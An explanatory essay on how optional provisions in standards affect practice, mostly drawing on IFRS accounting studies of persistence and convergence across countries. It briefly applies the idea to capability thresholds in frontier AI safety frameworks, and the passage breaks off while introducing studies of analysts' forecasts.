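# Optional provisions in AI safety standards and their effect on national and developer practice

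## What optional provisions are and what it means for practice to stay intact

An optional provision, or "option", is a clause in a standard that lets those who adopt it choose between two or more methods or set a value themselves. Options are common in international standards on accounting, banking and product safety, and they now appear in rules for artificial intelligence. They make agreement easier because countries and companies with different practices can accept the same text. But if everyone may continue as before, a common standard might change very little. Governments and AI companies face this risk as they write common safety rules for the most capable AI systems.

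The clearest examples come from accounting. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, issues rules for company accounts called the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Many countries moved their listed companies to IFRS in 2005, and anyone can see from a company's annual report which of the permitted methods it chose.

### From text to practice

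The Croatian standards body HZN reproduces the usual definition of a standard, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that is not compulsory to follow. A law can still make a standard binding, as EU law did when it required listed companies to use IFRS. Codes of practice, statutes and public pledges fall outside both definitions, but they also set common terms for many adopters and may contain options.

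The international standard-setters in EU law are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. The European ones are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts from industry, public authorities, universities, trade unions, and consumer and environmental groups draft the technical content, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt a standard that the European Commission has requested.

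One reason standards contain options is the need for wide agreement. The IASB's predecessor needed 75% of its board's votes to pass a standard, and *International Variations in IFRS Adoption and Practice* (Nobes, 2011) lists the many national options in that body's standards as one result of this rule.

Only some provisions in a finished standard are binding. In ISO's drafting rules, which the Common Criteria (a standard for evaluating the security of IT products) reproduce, "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation. MEF, an industry association for network services, explains that an organisation claiming compliance has to meet the "shall" clauses but can ignore recommendations and permissions. Two standards on the same subject can therefore differ greatly in what they require, depending on the verbs they use.

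Next comes adoption, by a state, a company or both. The IEC's online vocabulary, in Electropedia's *taking over an international standard* (2013), notes that people can "implement" a standard in two ways. They may apply it directly in production or trade, or they may take it over into another document, which somebody else may then take over in turn. Every such step is a chance to alter the text. Nobes found six approaches to IFRS as of 2011:

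- Israel required listed companies to use whatever the IASB issued.
- Canada wrote the standards into its law without changing their substance.
- The EU examined them one by one and left out part of one.
- Australia reissued them as Australian standards, with edits meant to preserve full compliance.
- China took them as a starting point and made changes of its own.
- Switzerland allowed IFRS as one of several sets of rules for listed groups.

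All six can appear in a count of countries that "use" IFRS. Nobes (2013) later called the claim of very wide adoption "somewhere between an error and a misleading simplification" in *The continued survival of international differences under IFRS*.

After a standard is adopted, someone has to choose among its options and carry out the chosen method, which usually takes judgement and estimates. Someone may or may not then check the result. Nobes distinguishes those who make a rule, those who impose it and those who enforce it. In France's national accounting system, the state did all three. For IFRS in the UK, the IASB made the rules, an EU regulation imposed them, and a private review panel and the courts enforced them. Nobes argues that uniform rules are of limited use to someone comparing companies unless they lead to uniform practice.

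### Overt options, covert options and national discretions

An overt option is a choice that the drafters wrote into the text. For example, the IFRS standard on inventories lets a company measure the cost of its stock either by assuming that the oldest items leave first or by taking a weighted average. A company that chooses the weighted average must then calculate it properly. This is an *optional requirement*, which Electropedia (2013) defines as a requirement that an adopter must fulfil to comply with a particular option. Such a requirement may be one of several alternatives, or an extra that applies only in some circumstances.

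A covert option is room for choice created by vague wording or the need for judgement. Under IFRS, a company with past losses may record the future tax saving as an asset only if later taxable profits are "probable". Accountants from a cautious tradition might want much stronger evidence than others before calling profits probable, and both groups could claim to comply. Nobes listed 17 overt options in IFRS as of 2010 and gave 22 examples of covert ones. There are surely more covert options than that, since nobody can identify every phrase that people might read differently.

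A national discretion is an option that a government or regulator exercises for everyone under its authority. For example, the EU requires IFRS for the group accounts of listed companies but lets each member state decide whether to require, allow or ban IFRS for other accounts. Companies can choose for those other accounts only if their state allows IFRS without requiring it. Whether the option leaves practice intact can therefore depend on whether one means the state's practice or the company's.

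"Harmonised standard" has two meanings. In the general sense, it is a standard meant to align practice across countries. Electropedia's *harmonized standards* (2013) applies the term to standards from different bodies that make products interchangeable, or that let each side understand the other's test results. These standards may still differ in substance, including in their preferred alternatives. The same vocabulary uses the stricter term "identical standards" for those that match in both substance and presentation.

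The term is narrower in EU law, where a harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three European bodies adopts at the Commission's request to support a particular law. If the standard covers the law's requirements, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product or process that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. National standards bodies must withdraw any conflicting standard of their own within a reasonable time.

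Companies may depart from an EU harmonised standard, but they must then show that their own method satisfies the law, as Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian press article, explains. The standard as a whole is therefore optional, but following it is much easier than proving that another method complies. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the lobby group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

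### Eight ways to differ under one standard

Options only partly explain why practice varies among adopters of the same standard. *The survival of international differences under IFRS* (Nobes, 2006) divides the opportunities for variation into eight types, which Nobes's 2011 report illustrates. The examples below describe IFRS at that time; the IASB has since replaced several of the standards.

- Versions: the EU left out part of the standard on financial instruments, so companies there had more freedom in accounting for hedges than the IASB's own text gave them.
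- Translations: the English text treats an investment as equivalent to cash if it matures in "say, three months". The Portuguese translator dropped "say", which turned a guide into something closer to a limit.
- Transition rules: companies new to IFRS could carry over some old balance-sheet figures. Many British companies brought in a total for goodwill (the premium paid when buying another business) that mixed two earlier methods and meant very little.
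- Imperfect enforcement: in a country with no effective regulator, accounts that claim to follow IFRS might not do so, even after an audit.
- Gaps: the insurance standard placed few constraints on companies, so Australian insurers carried on with Australian methods and Spanish insurers with Spanish ones.
- Overt options: a company could show investment property at cost or at its current value.
- Covert options: a company had to test an asset for lost value only if it saw signs of a loss, and deciding what counts as a sign takes judgement.
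- Estimates: the yearly charge for a machine's wear depends on how long the company expects the machine to last.

The version of a standard that applies, its translation, its transition rules and its enforcement depend on where a company is. Where a standard has gaps, offers options or requires estimates, the company decides, although national habit, tax law or training may lead companies in the same country to make similar choices.

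Deleting every overt option would therefore leave seven sources of variation in place. Nobes still recommends that the IASB remove most overt options. These are by far the easiest to study, since a researcher can see which method a company used. Nobes argues that if national patterns appear in the visible choices, we should expect them in the hidden ones too. That is plausible because the same habits and incentives affect both, but it is an inference that nobody could confirm by reading annual reports.

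### Three meanings of "intact"

The claim that optional provisions leave practice intact can mean that nobody changed what they do, that the differences between groups did not shrink, or that adopters kept their earlier choice where the standard still allowed it. The third is persistence. Convergence is a fall in the differences between countries or companies after they adopt a common standard. A small invented case shows that persistence and convergence can vary separately, although people often treat them as opposites.

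Suppose ten firms in country X all use method A. In country Y, six firms use method B and four use method C. Both countries then adopt a standard that permits only A and B, so the four firms using C switch to B.

The standard led four of the 20 firms to change their practice, but persistence was complete because all 16 firms whose method stayed legal kept it. The two countries still share no method, since X uses only A and Y now uses only B, so comparing a firm in X with a firm in Y is no easier than before.

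Other responses to the same standard give different combinations. The last column of the table shows how many of the 100 possible pairs of one firm from X and one from Y use the same method. Before the standard, that number was zero.

| What the firms do | Firms that changed | Kept a method that stayed legal | Matching pairs across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four C firms move to B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 100 |
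| The four C firms move to A | 4 of 20 | 16 of 16 | 40 of 100 |
| All ten firms in Y move to A | 10 of 20 | 10 of 16 | 100 of 100 |
| All of X moves to B and all of Y to A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 100 |

The top two rows have the same figures for change and persistence, but the countries converge in only one of them. The bottom row is far-fetched, though it shows that all the countries could change without converging.

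The result also depends on which firms are compared. In the original case, a researcher who ignored nationality and compared all 20 firms would find that matching pairs rose from 66 of 190 to 90 of 190, or from 35% to 47%. That convergence is real, but all of it happened inside country Y. A study that pools every adopter can therefore show convergence even when the gap between countries hasn't changed.

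Nobes studied the three questions separately. He tested whether companies in five countries made the same choices in their first IFRS accounts, compared those choices with each country's earlier practice, and counted how many policies the same companies had changed three years later. He measured earlier practice mostly by what national rules had required or what large companies had usually done, rather than by each company's own record. That is reasonable where the old rules allowed no choice, but where they did allow one, a national pattern could survive even though some companies had switched.

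The persistence of a practice also does not show why a firm keeps it. The firm may keep method A out of inertia, because A is cheaper, or because it reviewed the alternatives and judged A best.

### Frontier AI and the three views

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A common standard could fix that level for every developer. Requiring each developer to set its own would be an overt option, and requiring "adequate" safeguards above the threshold without defining the word would be a covert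 one. Two developers could then both comply even if one acted much earlier, or did much more, than the other.

There are three main views of what would follow.

- Options preserve existing practice: adopters keep what they already do wherever the text lets them, as Kvaal and Nobes (2010), in *International differences in IFRS policy choice*, found for national accounting habits under IFRS.
- Common standards narrow practice over time, as adopters learn from one another and standard-setters remove options in later revisions.
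- Incentives and enforcement decide the outcome, so that what adopters stand to gain, and whether anyone checks on them, matters more than how many options the text contains.

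## The case that options preserve existing practice

When listed companies in Europe and Australia moved to IFRS in 2005, most kept the accounting method they already used where the new standards allowed more than one. The best evidence comes from Kvaal and Nobes, who read the annual reports of 232 large companies in Australia, the UK, France, Spain and Germany and recorded each company's choices on 16 overt options.

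### First choices under IFRS

These countries had the five largest stock markets that required IFRS at the time, and the companies came from their main share indices. Most of the companies were in their first year of IFRS, although many German ones had switched earlier. Nobes points out that large companies are the most international in any country, so if they follow national habits, smaller ones probably do too.

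Some of the 16 options concern layout, such as whether a company lists cash first or last on its balance sheet. Others change the figures, such as whether a company shows investment property at cost or at its current value. For each option, Kvaal and Nobes tested whether companies in different countries made different choices.

Kvaal and Nobes used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those we would expect if country made no difference. Suppose that 90 of 100 companies in one country use method A, but only 10 of 100 in another. If country made no difference, we would expect 50 users and 50 non-users in each, so all four counts are off by 40. Squaring each gap, dividing it by the expected count and adding up the results gives 4 × 40²/50 = 128. Chance alone would produce a total above 6.6 only about once in a hundred times, so we can reject the hypothesis that practice is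 the same in both countries "at the 1% level". Kvaal and Nobes could reject it at that level on 14 of the 16 issues, and at the 5% level on the other two.

With enough companies, however, even a trivial difference passes this test. If 550 of 1,000 companies in one country used method A and 450 of 1,000 did in the other, the total would be 20, still far above the threshold. Kvaal and Nobes therefore also report Cramér's coefficient, which measures how strong the association is. For a choice between two methods, it is the chi-square total divided by the number of companies (many statisticians report the square root instead). That gives 128/200 = 0.64 in the first example and 20/2,000 = 0.01 in the second. The coefficient ranges from 0, where knowing a company's country doesn't help predict its choice, to 1, where the country predicts the choice perfectly.

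The coefficient was 0.893 for the order of the balance sheet, because every Australian company put cash first and almost all companies elsewhere put it last. It was only 0.054 for showing property, plant and equipment at fair value (roughly, what the assets would sell for today), because few companies in any country did this. The low figure doesn't count against persistence, since German, French and Spanish rules had required companies to show these assets at cost, and none of the companies there switched to fair value when IFRS allowed it.

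The table shows the percentage of companies that used each method in 2005/6 for six of the issues. "Required" means the country's earlier rules mandated the method, and "not allowed" means they mandated a different one. Where there is no label, Nobes records no earlier requirement.

| Method | Australia | UK | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet lists cash last | 0 (not allowed) | 100 (required) | 85 (required) | 100 (required) | 96 (required) |
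| Expenses listed by type, such as wages | 30 | 14 | 24 | 45 | 96 (required) |
| Interest paid counted in operating cash flow | 91 (required) | 68 (not allowed) | 62 | 89 (required) | 39 |
| Some property, plant and equipment at fair value | 14 | 12 | 0 (not allowed) | 0 (not allowed) | 0 (not allowed) |
| Investment property at fair value | 43 | 73 (required) | 0 (not allowed) | 0 (not allowed) | 0 (not allowed) |
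| Joint ventures included line by line | 5 (not allowed) | 22 (not allowed) | 31 | 81 (required) | 85 (required) |

Differences between countries can have causes other than earlier practice. Companies in the same country might, for instance, share auditors who prefer a certain layout. Kvaal and Nobes therefore also compared pairs of countries where earlier practice predicted a difference. For example, British and Australian balance sheets had shown net assets and those in the other three countries had not, so that issue gave six pairs. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 62 of the 82 comparisons and at the 5% level in another 12.

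If earlier practice had no influence, we would expect only about four of the 82 comparisons to reach the 5% level by chance. The comparisons reuse the same companies, so they are not independent, but a result this lopsided is hard to explain unless earlier practice had an influence. Nobes later dropped three of the issues and reported 68 comparisons on the remaining 13, of which only two failed. Most of the eight failures in the original study therefore probably came from the three dropped issues.

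Kvaal and Nobes also counted how often companies dropped a method that their national rules had required and IFRS still permitted. They did so in 2.9% of possible cases in Spain, 5.0% in Germany, 5.4% in France, 13% in Australia and 19% in the UK. Even British companies, then, kept the earlier method about four times out of five. The table shows some of the British departures, such as the roughly one-quarter of companies that stopped showing investment property at fair value and the roughly two-thirds that moved interest paid into operating cash flow.

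### One option in detail

For example, IFRS lets companies calculate the cost of the inventory they sell either by assuming that the oldest units leave first or by using a weighted average. Suppose a company buys ten units at £10 and then ten more at £12, and sells ten of them. The goods it sold cost £100 under the first method and £110 under the second, which makes its profit £10 lower.

British companies had mostly assumed that the oldest units leave first, but their rules also allowed the weighted average. German tax law restricted the use of methods other than the weighted average, so companies there tended to use it in each company's own accounts. It was then easiest to carry the same figures into the group's accounts, even though tax authorities don't use those. In 2005/6, 71% of German companies used only the weighted average and none used only the oldest-first method. In the UK, 29%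 used only the average and 50% used only oldest-first.

Kvaal and Nobes found that all 69 British companies kept the inventory method they had used before IFRS. The companies were split between methods, so the British figures look like weak evidence for a national habit. Studies that compare only national percentages would miss that each company kept its own method, and might conclude that British companies were choosing afresh.

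### Why companies keep their methods

Nobes gives four reasons to expect a company to keep its earlier method when a new standard permits it:

- Inertia: changing takes effort, and nobody has to do it.
- The original motive still applies. A method that suited the company's tax position or its investors before IFRS may suit them afterwards.
- Keeping the method saves money on data handling, training and audit.
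- People who read the accounts can compare them more easily with earlier years.

How long a company keeps its existing method should depend on which of these reasons applies. Inertia and the cost of switching should matter most in the first year, when the company is already busy with many compulsory changes. An unchanged motive could preserve a method for decades. Ball similarly argues that the incentives of companies and regulators stay mainly local under IFRS.

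British companies' treatment of interest provides some evidence that motive matters. The earlier rules, as Nobes classifies them, had put interest paid under financing. A company that keeps it there reports a higher operating cash flow, which makes the business look healthier. In 2005/6, 24 British companies did so. Moving the interest to operating would have cut their operating cash flow by 20.3% on average, compared with 15.6% for the companies that did count it as operating. The difference is significant at the 1% level. At Cable & Wireless, the move would have turned £56 million of operating cash flow into a small deficit. Nobes concludes that managers wanted to make the figure look better. Companies with more to gain from the old treatment were apparently more likely to keep it, which inertia alone would not explain.

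### Three years later

If companies had kept their old methods only to get through a difficult first year, many should have changed them soon afterwards. *IFRS Policy Changes and the Continuation of National Patterns of IFRS Practice* (Kvaal and Nobes, 2012) examines the same companies' reports for 2008/9. Nobes's 2011 report gives similar results for 13 issues and the 210 companies that still published IFRS accounts (most of the others had been taken over).

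| | Australia | UK | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from earlier national requirements on adopting IFRS | 13% | 19% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Average number of changes per company over the next three years | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Companies keeping pension gains and losses out of profit, 2005 | 73% | 83% | 45% | 21% | 14% |
| The same, 2008 | 86% | 86% | 63% | 50% | 63% |

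Even Spanish companies changed only 1.25 of the 13 policies on average, and some of those changes were early responses to the IASB's plans to remove options. Excluding changes connected with the standards under revision, 83% of Australian and 85% of British companies changed nothing. Nobes still found differences between countries, significant at the 1% level, on every issue except the measurement of property, plant and equipment.

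French and Spanish companies nevertheless made more changes after adopting IFRS than when they adopted it. Nearly all of the later changes moved them away from their earlier national requirements. A few topics account for most of the effect. Kvaal and Nobes suggest that companies may have been learning to use the options, though they also consider other explanations.

The main topic was pensions, whose future cost companies must estimate. Actuarial gains and losses arise when these estimates change or turn out wrong. Since 2004, IFRS had allowed companies to report these gains and losses immediately but outside profit, as British companies already did. Companies could also put them straight into profit, or ignore small ones and spread the rest over several years. Most companies had losses in this period, so the British method protected their reported profit. Earlier French and Spanish rules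 had not offered this method, and few French or Spanish companies used it in 2005. By 2008, half of the French companies and 63% of the Spanish ones did.

This result complicates the view that options preserve practice, because the option that let British companies continue as before also gave Continental companies an attractive way to change. An option seems to allow existing practice to continue without guaranteeing that it will. Companies may switch to another permitted method once they notice that it offers a clear benefit.

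The persistence on other topics may also partly reflect the IFRS standard on accounting policies, which restricts later changes. A company usually has to argue that a new method gives better information or that its circumstances have changed. Some companies may have wanted to switch but doubted that they could justify it. Choice was also restricted in the Australian figures for 2005/6, because Australia had deleted some options from its version of IFRS, leaving companies there with no choice on two of the 16 issues that year. The choices were back by 2008/9, yet Australian companies still made very few changes.

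Some differences last much longer than three years because the transition rules built them into the balance sheet. British companies had generally written off goodwill bought before 1998, and carried it into IFRS at zero. A French company with a similar history would usually have carried it in at a positive value. Nobes thinks this gap will last for ever unless the French company's goodwill loses value.

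Smaller companies probably keep their existing practices more often than these studies found. Nobes compared the 2008 reports of the largest German companies with those of the 25 smallest listed companies outside finance. Among the large companies, 83% grouped expenses by function (such as the cost of sales), a layout that German law had not allowed until 1987, compared with 36% of the small ones. For pensions, 74% of the large companies used the British method, compared with 25% of the small ones. The sample is small and covers one country, but most companies are closer in size to the small ones.

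### Evidence from more countries

Romania followed several years later, requiring its listed companies to use IFRS in their individual accounts from 2012. Istrate (2015), in *The persistence of the accounting policies after the transition to IFRS*, studied about 80 of these companies and found that they mostly kept their earlier policies on valuing inventory and fixed assets, calculating depreciation, and presenting expenses and cash flows. However, Romanian rules had already borrowed a good deal from international standards, so many companies could do this without much difficulty.

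Balance sheet layout was different. Romanian rules had required a list format since 2001, but in group accounts, where IFRS let companies choose, between 64% and 70% used a two-sided table in each year from 2007 to 2011. Companies may follow a national rule for years without preferring what it requires, and an option then lets them stop.

In *IFRS Practices and the Persistence of Accounting System Classification*, Nobes (2011) grouped eight countries by the IFRS choices of their largest listed companies in 2008/9. The groups matched those he had proposed in 1983, long before any of these countries required IFRS. His report on the original five countries found a similar split, with Australia and the UK on one side and Germany, France and Spain on the other.

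Researchers usually group countries by their choices using cluster analysis. The researcher finds the two countries with the most similar choices, replaces them with their average, and repeats this until every country has joined a group. The results depend heavily on which choices the researcher includes. Lourenço, Sarquis and colleagues (2015) extended the analysis to more of Europe and found four groups.

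In the largest of these studies, *How arbitrary are international accounting classifications?*, Nobes and Stadler (2013) tested how much such decisions matter. They collected 5,689 choices on 14 topics by 514 companies in 12 jurisdictions, mostly from reports for 2011. The jurisdictions were the original five plus Italy, Switzerland, Canada, South Africa, South Korea, Hong Kong and mainland China. They then repeated the grouping with different sets of topics, countries and industries.

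Changing the topics could change the groups a great deal. Nobes and Stadler say that someone could use their data to support or refute the idea that a country's legal tradition shapes its accounting. But Italy and Spain were always in the same group, and never in the same group as the UK. Leaving out individual countries or industries made little difference, with minor exceptions, so the national patterns are unlikely to be only a by-product of, say, Canada having many oil and mining companies. The finding that countries differ is therefore more reliable than any particular grouping of them.

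### More variety inside a country

Nobes and Stadler also point out that moving to IFRS increased the variety of practice within some countries. IFRS contained many more overt options than French and German national rules, so a French company that previously had one permitted method might now have two or three.

Accounting for joint ventures, businesses that two or more companies control together, is a good example. A company can include its share of the venture's sales, cash and debts line by line, or show its stake as a single figure. Before IFRS, Spain required the line-by-line method and the UK required the single figure. British companies that followed the rules therefore all used the same method, which differed from the one compliant Spanish companies used.

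In 2005/6, 22% of British companies and 85% of Spanish ones used the line-by-line method. If we pick two British companies at random, the chance that they used the same method is 0.22² + 0.78², or about 66%. For one British and one Spanish company, it is 0.22 × 0.85 + 0.78 × 0.15, or about 30%. The new standard made British companies harder to compare with each other and somewhat easier to compare with Spanish ones, but roughly four in five companies in each country still used the method their old rules had required.

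Someone who wants comparable accounts across Europe might accept that trade, but a British investor who owns only British shares has lost something, at least on this topic. A standard with options can therefore leave most practice in place and still reduce uniformity where a strict national rule previously applied.

### What these studies can't measure

The most serious objection is that Kvaal and Nobes chose these issues because IFRS offered options on them. Their sample leaves out topics where IFRS permitted only one method and companies had to adopt it. The low departure rates therefore reflect what companies did when they had a choice, not how much of their accounting stayed the same. Kvaal and Nobes allow for this by claiming only that national practice continues where IFRS permits it.

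Adopting IFRS did standardise some things. IFRS requires a cash flow statement, which many Continental systems had not. It also requires companies to spread the profit on a long construction contract over the project if they can estimate the outcome reliably, whereas French, German and Italian national rules for individual companies tended to delay the profit until the work was finished. Another study, *The persistence of international accounting differences as measured on transition to IFRS*, compared shareholders' equity under the old national rules with the IFRS figure for the same companies. Adopting IFRS changed this important balance sheet total, and the size of the change differed significantly between countries with strong and weak stock markets.

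None of these studies measures how much practice IFRS preserved overall. That would require a list of all the topics IFRS covers, weighted by how much each matters to readers of accounts.

A related objection is that many of the persistent differences are cosmetic. Nobes groups the options by how much trouble they cause. The order of the balance sheet is unlikely to mislead anyone, and an alert analyst can correct for the treatment of interest or pension losses. But outsiders can't convert a joint venture shown as a single figure into line-by-line amounts, or expenses by type into expenses by function, because the accounts don't contain the necessary detail. The strongest association in the first study, 0.893, was for the order of the balance sheet, which matters least. Istrate reports a similar finding by Stadler and Nobes (2014), that national factors matter most for choices that don't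 change the figures.

Even so, some persistent differences are large enough to matter. By 2008/9, 91% of Spanish companies but only 16% of German ones included joint ventures line by line, which made the Spanish companies' sales and cash look much larger by comparison. Pension accounting could matter even more for a single company. Volkswagen's reported profit before tax of €1,722 million in 2005 excluded pension losses of €1,231 million. An analyst could include those losses, but only after noticing where they were reported.

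It is also unclear whether covert options follow the same pattern, as Nobes expects. Wehrfritz and Haller (2014) partly tested this in a study of Germany and the UK, summarised by Istrate. They found that earlier national practice continued more strongly in explicit options than in interpretations and estimates. This is only one comparison of two countries, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume covert options follow national practice as closely as explicit ones.

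Finally, the persistence of national differences might be a good thing. Countries differ in their contracts, industries, tax systems and ways of financing companies, so a single method might describe some businesses badly. On this view, options let a standard fit local conditions, and continued differences are a sign that the options work.

Nobes accepts that differences can be useful in accounts meant for domestic purposes, such as calculating tax, but he is much less sympathetic to them when companies compete for the same international investors. He argues that if two kinds of transaction need different accounting, the standard should specify how to tell them apart and require one method for each. A free choice lets a company pick a method for reasons unrelated to the transaction. Nobes found no economic reason for German and Spanish companies to treat joint ventures so differently, and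 no obvious justification for keeping any of the 13 options he studied.

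## The case that common standards narrow practice over time

Kvaal and Nobes found that companies keep their earlier methods where IFRS permits them, but the IASB can change what IFRS permits. Half of the 16 choices they studied will have gone, or mostly gone, by 2027. Those who think common standards narrow practice see a list of options as only a first step. Countries adopt the standard because it offers options, methods not on the list are banned, and the standard-setter learns which of the permitted methods companies use. It can then shorten the list.

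### How a list of options can shrink

Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021) report in *IFRS* that 144 jurisdictions required IFRS for companies listed on their stock markets by 2020. They argue that national legislators preferred IFRS to existing foreign rules, especially American ones, because it seemed more flexible.

Flexibility can also put adopters off. Securities regulators pressed the IASB's predecessor to cut options before they would endorse its standards, and their international organisation endorsed them only in May 2000. According to *The effects of mandatory IFRS adoption in the EU* (2015), a research review by the British accountancy body ICAEW, the standards became a realistic choice for the EU only as their quality improved. The IASB's predecessor therefore had to keep enough options to satisfy governments while cutting enough to satisfy the regulators.

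Some practice changes on the day a standard takes effect, because the standard bans methods outside its list. For example, the international inventory standard once let companies assume that they sell their newest units first, but the IASB banned this method from 2005. A company that buys ten units at £10, then ten at £12, and sells ten would report a cost of £120 under that method, and £100 or £110 under the two that remain. The ban therefore cuts the largest possible gap between two such companies from £20 to £10, although each can still use either remaining method.

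Companies have to describe their accounting policies, which makes the remaining choices easier to see. A 2021 amendment requires them to disclose "material accounting policy information", and the IASB's guidance lists the use of a permitted option as one reason a policy may be material. Investors can then ask why a company differs from its competitors, and the IASB can find out which options matter. Companies can also copy each other, which may partly explain why French and Spanish companies moved to the British treatment of pension losses.

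Removing an option from a standard should be easier after governments have adopted the standard than before. A government that dislikes one amendment must either accept it or depart from a standard that its companies and foreign investors already use. By then, fewer companies may also be using the method that the option allows.

However, a list of options probably won't shrink unless someone has the authority and motive to shorten it. Before IFRS, EU accounting rules rested on company law directives that left many choices to member states. According to ICAEW, officials were concerned that these directives had done too little to harmonise accounts and had become out of date. Changing them required a new political agreement, whereas the IASB routinely revises its standards.

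### Which options the IASB has closed

The table shows which eight of the 16 choices in the 2010 study were closed. The dates are for financial years starting on or after 1 January.

| Choice in 2005/6 | Rule after the change | From | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on loans to build an asset: count it as an expense at once, or add it to the asset's cost | Add it to the cost | 2009 | Assets shown at fair value, and goods made repeatedly in large quantities |
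| Statement of equity: show all changes, or only gains and losses | Show all changes, with dealings with owners kept separate | 2009 | Whether to report income in one statement or two |
| Pension gains and losses: in profit, outside profit, or spread over years (the "corridor") | Report them at once, outside profit | 2013 | The underlying estimates |
| Joint ventures: line by line, or as a single figure | Single figure | 2013 | Joint operations, which stay line by line |
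| Operating profit: show it or leave it out | Show it, using a common definition | 2027 | Judgement about a company's main business |
| Results of associates (companies it influences but doesn't control): inside or outside operating profit | Outside | 2027 | Whether the company has enough influence for this rule to apply |
| Interest paid in the cash flow statement: operating or financing | Financing | 2027 | Separate rules for companies such as banks |
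| Dividends in the cash flow statement: several places | Paid under financing, received under investing | 2027 | Separate rules for companies such as banks |

The other eight choices remain in some form. Companies can still decide whether to list cash first or last, whether to show net assets on the balance sheet, whether to group expenses by type or by function, and how to set out operating cash flows. They can also choose how to measure inventory, investment property, other property and equipment, and some financial assets. The four measurement choices affect the figures themselves, so the IASB has left some of the more important choices open.

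The effect of removing an option depends on how many companies still use it. By 2008, at least half of the companies in each of the five countries already kept pension gains and losses out of profit. The IASB made this the only permitted method in 2011, with effect from 2013, so the new rule largely confirmed a change that was already under way.

Nearly all the Spanish companies still used the line-by-line method for joint ventures in 2008/9, but the IASB banned it for them in 2011. In 2005/6, the chance that a British and a Spanish company used the same method was about 30%. It rises to 100% if both follow the new standard for a joint venture.

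But the IASB left a smaller, covert option when it closed the overt one, because that standard requires companies to judge whether a business is a joint venture or a joint operation. It is a joint venture if the partners have rights only to its net assets. If they have direct rights to its assets and direct responsibility for its debts, it is a joint operation, and each partner still records its share line by line. Companies base this judgement on legal form, contracts and other facts.

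Companies in Australia made few changes even after the country restored the two options it had deleted. This is a hint that companies' tendency to keep their existing methods might also help keep practice narrow after options are closed, though the Australian companies may just have preferred those methods all along.

### What changes in 2027

The last four closures come from one new standard, the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*. It requires companies to show operating profit and profit before financing and income taxes, and they may adopt it early.

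Operating profit will be whatever remains after a company assigns income and expenses to investing, financing, tax and discontinued operations. BDO's *IFRS 18* gives the example of a company that had left a government grant for employee support out of operating profit. The new definition includes it. Grant Thornton's *Get ready for IFRS 18* explains that a company's share of the results of associates and joint ventures goes under investing instead.

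IFRS 18 also changes the cash flow statement. Interest and dividends that a company pays will count as financing, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for the new IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*. EY (2026) describes the old choice of classification as "largely" removed. Forvis Mazars' *From IAS 1 to IFRS 18* notes that companies such as banks and insurers are exceptions and get separate guidance.

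Most Australian and French companies counted interest paid as an operating cash flow in 2005/6. Any that still do will have to move it out of that category, unless they fall under the separate rules. Their operating cash flow will then look higher even though the business hasn't changed. Some British managers apparently continued to exclude interest from operating cash flow because it made their figures look better. The IASB has made companies easier to compare by requiring this more flattering treatment.

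### Did accounts become more comparable?

Counting closed options shows what the rules allow. Other researchers have asked whether similar companies in different countries report more similar figures after adopting IFRS.

Yip and Young (2012) studied 17 European countries in *Does mandatory IFRS adoption improve information comparability?* and concluded that it does. They measured how similarly companies turn economic events into accounting figures, how much investors can learn from one company's results about companies abroad, and how similar the information in profits and equity is across countries. They also checked that IFRS had not made different businesses look more alike, which would be false comparability.

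Cascino and Gassen (2015), in *What drives the comparability effect of mandatory IFRS adoption?*, were more sceptical. They studied 9,848 listed companies in 29 countries, 14 of which had adopted IFRS. For each company, they estimated an equation linking its yearly profit to the return on its shares, once for 2001–2004 and again for 2005–2008.

Suppose a German company's profit, as a percentage of its market value, is 2 plus 0.1 times its share return, and a French competitor's is 3 plus 0.3 times its return. In a year when the German shares return 20%, the German equation predicts a profit of 4% and the French one predicts 9%. This five-point gap measures how differently the two companies' profits reflect the same news. Cascino and Gassen averaged these gaps over pairs of companies in the same industry. They also ran a version based on cash flows, because some stock markets might react to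 news more efficiently than others.

IFRS changed accounting rules much more in some countries than in others. Cascino and Gassen counted the differences between each pair of national rulebooks and tested whether comparability rose most where IFRS removed the most differences. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of differences removed raised a pair's comparability ranking by only 1.2 percentage points. Of the four versions of the measure they tried, three showed an effect in the expected direction, and two of those effects were statistically significant.

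The small effect may partly reflect a noisy measure. Each equation uses only four yearly observations, and errors in the equations would distort the rankings and hide part of any real change. Even before IFRS, when national rules differed widely, a quartile-to-quartile difference in the similarity of two countries' rules was associated with a ranking difference of only 2.3 points. Cascino and Gassen got similar results from half-yearly data, but roughly two-thirds of those observations came from the US and Japan.

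The timing matters more for the view that practice narrows over time. Cascino and Gassen used data ending in 2008, before any of the closures in the table took effect, so they tested what happened when countries adopted the list of options but could not test what happened when the IASB shortened it.

Studies of analysts' profit forecasts give some evidence about later years. Forecasts should improve if accounts become easier to compare, although better information about each company would also help. ICAEW summarises several of these studies:

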